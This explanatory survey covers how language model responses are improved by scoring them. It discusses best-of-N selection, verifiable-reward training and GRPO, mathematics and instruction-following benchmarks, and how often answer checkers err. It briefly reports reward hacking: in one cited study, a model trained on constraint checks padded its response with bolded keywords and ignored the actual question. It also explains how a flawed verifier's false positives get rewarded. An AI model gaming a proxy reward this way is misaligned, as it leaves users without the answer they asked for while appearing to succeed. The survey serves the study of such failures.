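# Mathematical reasoning and instruction following as test tasks for reward-driven optimisation of language model responses

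## Tasks, rewards and ways of improving a response

Reward-driven optimisation methods improve a language model's answers by scoring its responses and favouring those that score well. A language model samples each token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Some methods use the scores to choose among several attempts, while others train the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers test both kinds mostly on mathematics problems with a known answer and on requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. The base model here is the language model that supplies the responses, before any search or further training on the reward. It may already be a finished chat model.

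### Two requests, from prompt to returned answer

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) printed several attempts by models they had adapted from GPT-3 to calculate how much food a kennel needs for a week. The kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, so the kennel needs 21 kilograms a day, or 147 a week. One attempt added 5 × 7 for the shepherds to 2 × 7 for the bulldogs and got 49. Another multiplied each breed's ration by seven but left out the number of dogs, and got 56. A third followed the steps above and got 147.

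Suppose one base model had produced all three responses. Someone with the answer key can extract the last number from each response and compare it with 147, which gives scores of 0, 0 and 1. A user with a new problem has no key, so the score must come from another source, such as a second model that has learned from many graded solutions to estimate the probability that a response is correct. If its estimates are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.80, the system returns the third response.

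The second request comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). A user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. Of three imagined responses, the first gives only John Gamgee, London, 1876. The second is just as short but names the wrong man. The third gives the right facts within a 600-word history of skating. A program that checks only the word count scores these 1, 1 and 0. The correct short answer and the false one tie, so a system with no other score can only choose between them at random.

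The true reward is the quality we want, which is a correct solution in mathematical reasoning and an answer that serves the whole request in instruction following. The proxy reward is the score that the search or training uses instead. It often comes from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a response. A false positive is a bad response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good one that it rejects.

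Both errors are easy to construct for the kennel problem. A response could reason that three shepherds times seven days makes 21, and that 21 times seven makes 147. This ignores the bulldogs and the method is wrong, but the last number is right. Conversely, a sound solution that ends "147 kilograms, enough for all 5 dogs" fails a checker that reads only the last number, because that number is 5. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, note that the intended reward is usually just a correct final answer, and that flawed steps that lead to a correct answer count as a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

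The ice rink example has a different problem. The word counter counts correctly, but it scores only one part of the request. Constraint satisfaction, which is whether a response meets the checkable requirements attached to a request, differs from response quality, which is how well it answers the request itself. To measure response quality, researchers use a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model is trained, usually on human preferences, to give a response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Both are imperfect proxies for response quality.

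Small errors in a proxy reward matter more when a system searches for high-scoring responses than when it only scores them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain this statistically. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true but unobserved utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the learned reward that serves as its proxy. The search picks the response with the largest $\hat r$, which may score highest because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The error at that response is therefore the one that matters, and it can be large even when the average error over all responses is small.

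Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that combines mathematical reasoning with instruction following. The prompt is a word problem about the price at which a flower shop makes the most profit, and it also requires at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and a handful of unrelated keywords. A model trained only on whether it met such requirements responded by repeating the keywords in bold type, without mentioning the shop's price.

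### Selecting, steering and training

The simplest use of a reward leaves the base model alone and selects among finished responses. In best-of-N, the system samples N responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a prompt $x$ and returns the one with the highest proxy reward:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Cobbe and colleagues applied this method to grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, sampled 100 solutions from it for every training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, on those labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest, which helped about as much as making the base model thirty times larger. The verifier serves as a reward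 model, since the system uses its predicted probabilities to rank solutions.

Selection can only choose from the responses the base model produces. Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to good responses, and it is often measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the base model solves the kennel problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@k is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 30% for one attempt, 76% for four and 97% for ten. Best-of-N would achieve these rates with a perfect scorer. With a real scorer it achieves less, and the shortfall measures how much accuracy is lost to the scorer's mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) evaluated reward models this way. It kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, let each reward model choose among that model's samples, and counted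 how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

A reward can also steer a response while the model is still writing it. A search program lets the model write several openings, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues the rest. This requires a score for unfinished text, which an answer key cannot provide because there is no answer yet. Cobbe and colleagues' second model made a prediction after every token. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Lightman and colleagues trained one on 800,000 human labels of individual steps, but used it only to rank complete solutions, by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. For checkable instructions, a program can detect some failures early, such as a response breaking the ice-rink limit at its 487th word, but it cannot confirm a required closing phrase until the response ends.

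Revision is steering applied to whole drafts. The system scores or criticises a draft, adds the result to the prompt, and has the model write another version. Feedback that identifies the fault ("612 words, limit 486") gives the model more information than a score of zero alone.

Training, the third use, changes the model. In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, a reward scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Until recently the score usually came from a reward model fitted to human preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, put a verifier in its place and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Their reward $v(x,y)$ is 10 if the response passes and 0 if it does not, and training maximises the average of

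$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where the second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on how far the response probabilities of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Earlier work had trained models on the correctness of mathematical answers. Lambert and colleagues applied the same recipe to mathematics and to checkable instructions together, with 14,973 mathematics problems and, by coincidence, exactly as many instructions with constraints attached. In their model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on one mathematics benchmark (GSM8K), from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder one (MATH), and from 81.1% to 82.4% on checkable instructions (IFEval). These are modest gains, on a model that had already been through two earlier rounds of training.

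Most later work on RLVR replaces the algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Both need a standard for what counts as a good score on a given prompt, since a pass on an easy problem carries little information. PPO gets it from a value model, a further network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. If response $i$ receives reward $r_i$ from the verifier, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its advantage is

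$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. If one of four attempts at the kennel problem passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Had three of the four passed, a pass would earn only +0.58. When all four pass, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Doing without the value model saves memory: a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), counts two sets of model weights in place of three. The price is more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and there the scores came from a trained reward model; the pairing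 with a 0-or-1 verifier became standard afterwards. The formula is indifferent to where a 1 came from, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false positives included.

Best-of-N generates N responses every time someone asks a question, while training uses compute in advance and afterwards needs only one response per question. Training also shifts the distribution from which later responses come, so responses that exploit a flaw in the proxy can become common even if the base model would rarely have produced them.

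### The benchmarks

**Mathematics.** GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifiers, has about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and scoring compares the final number with the reference answer. Contractors who re-solved a sample of the problems disagreed about the answer on 1.7% of them, so a difference of a point or two near 100% accuracy means little. Lambert and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model already scored 93.5% in 2024.

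MATH is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The model must put its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer, normalises it and checks that it exactly matches the reference. Normalising treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignores units and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. The best model of 2021 scored 6.9%, while a computer science doctoral student who was not fond of mathematics solved 8 of 20 sampled problems.

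MATH-500 is a by-product of Lightman and colleagues' work on a process reward model. They wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training data and kept 500 for evaluation. Others have since adopted those 500 as a benchmark. This matters to anyone who trains on "MATH", because part of the original test set is now used for training. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions.

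AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies some of the problems in MATH, and Hendrycks and colleagues place them at the top level of difficulty. Researchers also use recent AIME exams as a separate benchmark. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which leaves almost no doubt about formatting. Each exam has only 15 problems, so one problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

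**Checkable instructions.** IFEval, the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as word counts, required or forbidden keywords, a given number of bullet points, output in JSON (a data format), and no commas. A short program checks each type. IFEval measures accuracy by prompt and by instruction, each with strict and loose scoring. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the response meets all its constraints, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. GPT-4 scored 77% on the first and 84% on the second in 2023. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes asterisks used for bold type, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:") or the last line. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring accepts some good responses that strict scoring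 would reject, but also some bad ones, such as a text that meets its word limit only after a line is removed.

IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues, keeps IFEval's format but tests whether models have learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 types in IFEval. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests that had not been public with 58 new types of constraint, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In 2025 many leading models that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. In one of its settings, the model must rewrite an existing answer to fit a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues checked by hand that no constraint conflicts with the request it is attached to.

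**Open-ended requests.** AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions without checkable answers, typical of what users asked an early chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. An LLM judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate depended strongly on length. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and calculated a length-controlled win rate by setting the length difference to zero. Under the same test, this win rate ranged only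 from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard also uses an LLM judge, with harder prompts that an automatic pipeline selects from crowdsourced ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a cost of about $20 per evaluation and 98.6% agreement with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote. That agreement is on how models rank when results are averaged over many prompts. A reward must distinguish the better of two responses to a single prompt, which is harder, and a judge that ranks models well can still often get individual comparisons wrong.

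## Why mathematics and instruction following are chosen

The case for these test tasks rests on four premises. First, researchers can measure the true reward easily and separately from the proxy they are testing. Second, the base model produces both good and bad responses, so choosing among its samples can improve the result. Third, the problems vary in difficulty and leave room for improvement. Fourth, findings about a method also apply to tasks that have no checker. Four example requests help to test these premises: the sum 348 + 597, a proof that there are infinitely many primes, a recipe for lentil soup in at most 100 words, and an essay to persuade a town council to close a street to cars.

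### A true reward that is cheap to measure

An experiment on a search method needs two scores for each response, a proxy reward for selecting a response and a true reward for checking whether the selection was good. If the same score were used for both, any method that raised it would look successful, including one that only exploited its errors. On a mathematics benchmark, the proxy reward can come from a reward model and the true reward from comparing the response with the answer key.

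Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this arrangement on a scale that requires automatic checking. They sampled about 20,000 responses to every prompt from small open models, scored them with four reward models, and counted a response as good if its final answer was right. GSM8K alone took some 20 million responses per base model. When the reward models chose among 8,192 responses from Mistral-7B, the smallest lowered accuracy by 12% relative to a single response, while the largest raised it by 64%. Without the answer key, both would have looked like improvements, because the chosen response has the highest proxy reward either way. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge stood in for the true reward, they used 128 of the 805 questions and repeated each draw 5 times instead of 50.

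The sum passes this test, at least for anyone who has the answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. A proof has no final number to look up, but a specialist can read it, or the model can write it in Lean 4, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Epoch AI, a research group, charts results for ProofBench, a set of graduate-level problems on which a proof either passes the Lean checker or fails. For the recipe, a word counter can check the length, but somebody has to cook the soup to judge its quality. The essay is even harder to check, because its true reward is whether it changes the councillors' minds.

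The reward and the test score may not be separate measures. In instruction following, the same program often grades the benchmark and supplies the reward. RLVR on mathematics has a similar overlap, because the test problems are new but the rule for comparing final answers is the one used in training. Answer checkers do make errors, and a fault in that rule can raise the reward and the test score together, which the experiment cannot detect.

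### Samples that mix good and bad

Selection doesn't help when the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Frontier* how far Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is from either extreme. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and used a process reward model to choose among them. The table below includes AMC, the contest whose top scorers qualify for AIME.

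| Benchmark | One response | Best-of-32 | Pass@32 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | 86.4% | 93.7% | 59% |
| AMC 2023 | 54.5% | 65.0% | 90.5% | 29% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 47% |

The last column gives the share of the gap between one response and pass@32 that the reward model captured. All three benchmarks are suitable for comparing selection methods because selection can improve on a single response and the reward model captured only part of the possible gain.

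Reward-driven optimisation needs some of a model's attempts to be better than others. A current model adds 348 and 597 correctly on every attempt, which is why benchmarks use problems with several steps. Proofs tend to be too hard for a small model, and if every attempt fails, there is nothing to select. A recipe with a length requirement works well because some drafts will run to 90 words and others to 130. Drafts of an essay also differ, but only in degree, and two readers may rank them in opposite orders.

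However, the mix depends on both the model and the benchmark, and the researcher chooses both. A gain of ten points on MATH-500 depends partly on choosing a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems. The same method would gain almost nothing with a model that solves 99% of them. The gain is also little evidence of how the method performs on problems beyond the model's reach, such as the more than two-thirds of AIME problems on which all 32 attempts failed.

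### Graded difficulty and the missing headroom

Mathematics has the best difficulty scales of any test task. Besides the five levels of MATH, Epoch AI has a scale that merges two existing ratings of competition problems and applies across contests. When GPT-5 was the leading public model, the leading public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Olympiad proofs fit on the same scale. A sum gets harder with every digit, and a recipe request gets harder as the limit drops to 60 words or as more constraints are added. Essays have no agreed difficulty scale.

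Headroom is another matter, because the best models have used it up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models, counts GSM8K and MATH among the benchmarks on which top scores passed 90% by the end of 2025. The latest available scores are these:

- **GSM8K:** about 95% for Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, which still heads the list kept by the directory There's An AI For That. The directory describes the benchmark as mostly useful for a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is broken.
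- **MATH:** 99.4% for GPT-5 on the 500-problem subset in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, but 96.0% in Vals AI's *MATH 500*, where the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, has 96.4%. The two evaluators differ by far more than the top models do.
- **AIME:** 98.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 60 problems of 2024 and 2025, according to Vals AI's *AIME*.
- **IFEval:** 96.8% for the leading entry on LLM Reference in October 2026.

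Vals AI has stopped running both mathematics benchmarks on new models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MATH-500 score in the reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but notes that developers may omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as a state in which the top models score near the ceiling and chance could explain the differences between them. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ on a benchmark of $n$ items, both as fractions, and compute

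$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$R$ compares the spread of the top scores with the noise in them, and $S$ approaches 1 as the scores become indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$, rather than by $n$ as in an ordinary standard error, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. On the 60 AIME problems, the best score that Vals AI lists is 98.13% and the fifth-best is 96.67%. These scores give an $R$ of about 0.18 and an $S$ of about 0.97, which falls in the study's "very high" band. Even with the ordinary standard error, the two scores would need to differ by almost six points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7.

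Method papers of 2026 still use these benchmarks because saturation depends on which models one compares, and a method paper can choose a weaker one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves almost all of the AIME problems, but Vals AI measured 16% for Llama 3.3 70B on the same problems. *SimGuide* (2026), a paper on planning around a user's preferences, shows that methods can be easier to tell apart on a weaker model. Its benchmark gave a statistically clear result on all five comparisons between methods with Llama 3.3 70B, on three with GPT-4o, and on only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

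Access and cost also favour these tasks. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) improves a response by following the gradient of the reward back to the scores the model gave each token, which requires the weights of both the base model and the reward model. Few laboratories could pay for 20,000 responses per prompt from a frontier model. Harder benchmarks are also slow to develop. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that new tasks take so much time and money to write and verify that it is difficult to keep pace with the models.

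Testing where a model has room to improve is reasonable, but a method that helps a 7-billion-parameter model may do nothing for a model that rarely makes the mistakes the method corrects. Room to improve also does not guarantee a clear result. One of the search methods that Tran and colleagues propose scores 87.9% on MATH-500, against 86.4% for best-of-32. The 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores on 500 problems is about four points. Running both methods on the same problems narrows that margin, but the firmer finding is that the new method used about half as many tokens.

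Small models are also approaching the maximum score on IFEval. LFM3, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, scored 96.7% in November 2026, and LLM Stats lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0%. Researchers who want room for improvement now have to choose a model that is old as well as small, or switch to IFBench, which its developer, Ai2, describes as challenging even for frontier models.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

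Researchers search over 8,192 responses to problems like 348 + 597 to learn how the method might behave on requests like the essay, which have no answer key. They have some reason to hope the results will carry over, because best-of-N works the same way whatever the score measures, so a flaw in the method that shows up on mathematics should show up elsewhere too. A method that keeps soup recipes under 100 words may well keep other texts to length, but meeting the limit doesn't show that the soup tastes good. Lean can check a formal proof directly, so researchers don't have to infer the method's performance from other tasks, as they do for proofs in ordinary prose.

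A mathematical objection comes from Huang and colleagues, and it concerns the all-or-nothing reward. They measure coverage by comparing the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with a better policy $\pi^*$, meaning a better distribution over responses to the same prompt:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right], \qquad C_\infty = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

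$C$ and $C_\infty$ measure how many times more likely a response is under the better policy $\pi^*$ than under the base model. $C$ is the average of this ratio over the better policy's responses, and $C_\infty$ is the largest value. Suppose the base model solves a problem 30% of the time, and $\pi^*$ is the base model restricted to its correct solutions. Every correct solution is then 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely, so $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal. For the essay, suppose the base model writes a competent one 30% of the time and a brilliant one once in 100,000 attempts, while the better policy's rates are 99% and 1%. Then $C$ is about 13 and $C_\infty$ is 1,000.

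In Huang and colleagues' theory, a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when the largest factor is small, but can fall well short of the best possible method when only the average factor is small. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong is therefore the most favourable setting for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their more cautious method often failed to beat it clearly on GSM8K and MATH, and they expect different results if the proof were graded as well as the final answer. Two methods that perform equally well on mathematics may perform differently on essays.

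Wei's essay proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily solutions can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. He argues that such tasks are easier to train on because they allow many updates, each with a strong signal. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at checkable tasks than at others. If he is right, reward-driven methods should do best on mathematics and checkable instructions, and gains there will tend to overstate gains in essay writing.

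The evidence for the law is limited. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them, but he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, too few to show that AI solves such tasks more slowly. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended text answers. Age and the number of test items predicted saturation better. This is only weak evidence against Wei's claim, because answers to a benchmark like GSM8K can be free text and still contain a number to check.

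A better counterexample to Wei's law is that language models could already write fluent prose, which is hard to grade, when the best of them scored 6.9% on MATH. They learned to do so by imitating text, without a verifier, so the law looks more plausible for reinforcement learning than for AI progress in general. Tasks can also become easier to check. Wei describes how an answer key or a good set of test cases makes it easy to check a task that was tedious to check before, which suggests that progress depends partly on where people choose to build checkers.

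### Why papers pair the two, and where code fits

Mathematics and instruction following are used together because each isolates something different. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many ways to reach it. Wording and layout hardly matter, so a rise in accuracy mostly reflects better reasoning, or better recognition of good reasoning. The single answer also allows a control without any reward, in which the system returns the most common answer among its samples. Tran and colleagues got 83.3% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B by taking this vote over 32 samples. Best-of-32 gained ten points over a single response, and about three of them can be attributed to the reward model.

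No such vote is possible for the soup, since no two recipes will match. An instruction has many acceptable answers, and it tests control over the form of a text, often with little reasoning involved. It also allows partial credit. A recipe that respects the word limit but omits a required list of ingredients has met one of two constraints, so a search can keep that draft and fix the rest. A wrong integer doesn't show how close the response was to being correct. Prompt-level accuracy, the measure in Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, discards this partial credit in the final score.

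A method that depends on matching answers will therefore do well on mathematics and fail on instruction following, while one that depends on partial credit may do the reverse. Model developers use both tasks for a simpler reason, to cover several skills. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* shows the tests for Tülu 3 with MATH and GSM8K in the same group as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and IFEval in another.

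Code is an alternative to both families. Many different programs can solve the same problem, a computer can run the tests, and the share of tests passed gives partial credit. But it is hard to write tests that meet Wei's condition of "ample coverage". Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores on the benchmark also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software in training. The simpler HumanEval avoids many of these problems but, like GSM8K, has saturated. A failed program is also harder to interpret than a wrong sum, because the cause may be the algorithm, a misread specification or a forgotten detail of a software library. And passing coding tests is weak evidence that a model can follow an instruction such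 as keeping a recipe to 100 words.

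## Rewarding a correct final answer

Suppose a problem asks for the probability that two fair coins land the same way up. The dataset stores the reference answer as `\frac{1}{2}`, in LaTeX, the notation most mathematics datasets use. A response works through the four outcomes and ends with `\boxed{0.5}`.

An answer checker first copies the final answer from the marked box. It then normalises it and the reference answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and units and writing variant commands in one form, and tests whether the two are equivalent. A plain string comparison would not match "0.5" with `\frac{1}{2}`, but a numerical comparison would, since both evaluate to 0.5. A symbolic comparison also covers answers with variables, such as $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$. It uses a computer algebra program to subtract one expression from the other and check that the difference simplifies to zero. The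 checker returns 1 if any test succeeds and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning, so "correct" in this section means only that the final answer is right.

### How often checkers are wrong

Each of these steps can go wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often, without asking any person or model to grade an answer. The audit rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning and submits the rewrite as if a model had produced it, so any rejection is certainly a false negative. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers.

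The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. A string normaliser derived from the DeepSeekMath project accepted the most. A cascade that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. It never marked an equivalent answer wrong, but it failed to parse the remaining 12.7% and gave no verdict on them. Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% in its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. The two settings gave different results on half of the cases.

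Difficult notation caused few of the failures. In Math-Verify's default setting, 93.0% of them came from white space and punctuation, and a full stop after a correct expression could cause a rejection. The percentages are not error rates on real responses, because models do not write all these variants equally often and 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without the synthetic answers, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%. Still, accuracy scores on MATH from different checkers are not quite the same measurement, and Xin notes that papers almost never state the configuration.

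The audit also found false positives caused by the cascade's numerical test, which allows a relative difference of 0.01%. The test rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. AIME answers stop at 999, so the fault cannot affect that exam, but it could affect a word problem about the price of a house.

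In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the best figures for responses actually written by models. They sampled responses to problems from four mathematics datasets used in training and used GPT-4o to judge which final answers matched the reference, after confirming that its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong open model. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 0.99 for all three. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, averaged 0.86 for the weakest checker and 0.93 for the best. At a recall of 0.86, 14% of correct responses receive no reward. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had $\pi/4$, and another wrote out $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference had the binomial coefficient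 $C_n^4$.

Rule-based checkers rejected a larger share of correct responses as models became stronger and problems harder. The weakest checker recognised only 78% of correct responses on the most difficult of the four datasets, and the three checkers recognised 35% to 58% on a collection that includes physics and finance questions.

A language model can mark 45° as equivalent to $\pi/4$. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the responses that the rules rejected, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combination. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

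Model-based verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also describe an exception, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

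The reference answer can also be wrong, and then even a flawless comparison gives the wrong reward. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which 16.4% of the model answers collected as wrong were in fact right, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed. The risk is greater on harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, marks responses automatically and only by their final answers. If a model outperforms the people who wrote the answer key, some of its apparent failures may be errors in the key, and training with that key would reward the model for reproducing them.

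### How much of the signal survives

Suppose a checker accepts wrong responses at a rate $f_+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $f_-$, and suppose these rates are the same for every response of each kind. A correct response then earns $1-f_-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $f_+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a share $a$ of the responses is correct, the average reward is

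$$q = a(1-f_-) + (1-a)f_+ = f_+ + aJ$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In a large group, a correct response then averages $(1-f_-) - q = (1-a)J$ and a wrong one averages $f_+ - q = -aJ$. With a perfect checker, these values would be $1-a$ and $-a$, so the checker's errors multiply both by $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which makes the average gap between correct and wrong responses $J/\sigma$.

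A checker with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 14% has a $J$ of 0.84 whatever the model, but the share of rewarded responses that are wrong depends heavily on the model. If 5% of responses are correct, the checker rewards 4.3% of all responses correctly (0.05 × 0.86) and 1.9% incorrectly (0.95 × 0.02), so about 31% of the rewarded responses are wrong. If 80% are correct, it rewards 68.8% correctly and 0.4% incorrectly, so only about 0.6% of the rewarded responses are wrong. A precision of 0.99 measured on a strong model is therefore a poor guide to the same checker's precision when a weak model starts training on hard problems. The language-model verifier from the MATH-500 comparison has a $J$ of about 0.50, and if only 5% of responses were correct, about 88% of the responses it rewarded would be wrong.

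Even then, correct responses would earn more on average than wrong ones, and training would still push in the right direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this observation into a theory of the whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong response to a prompt, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model, with one type of good response and one type of bad,

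$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong responses die out when $J$ is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero there is no systematic change. As long as $J$ is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The equation also implies that progress is slow when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and that a model which never solves a problem will keep failing it, because there is no correct response to reward.

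Gupta and Joshi tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems while corrupting the rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the theory predicts the same final result for all positive values of $J$ only after unlimited training, so slower learning gives a worse result when the training budget is fixed. The runs ended at a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At a $J$ of 0.3, they ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

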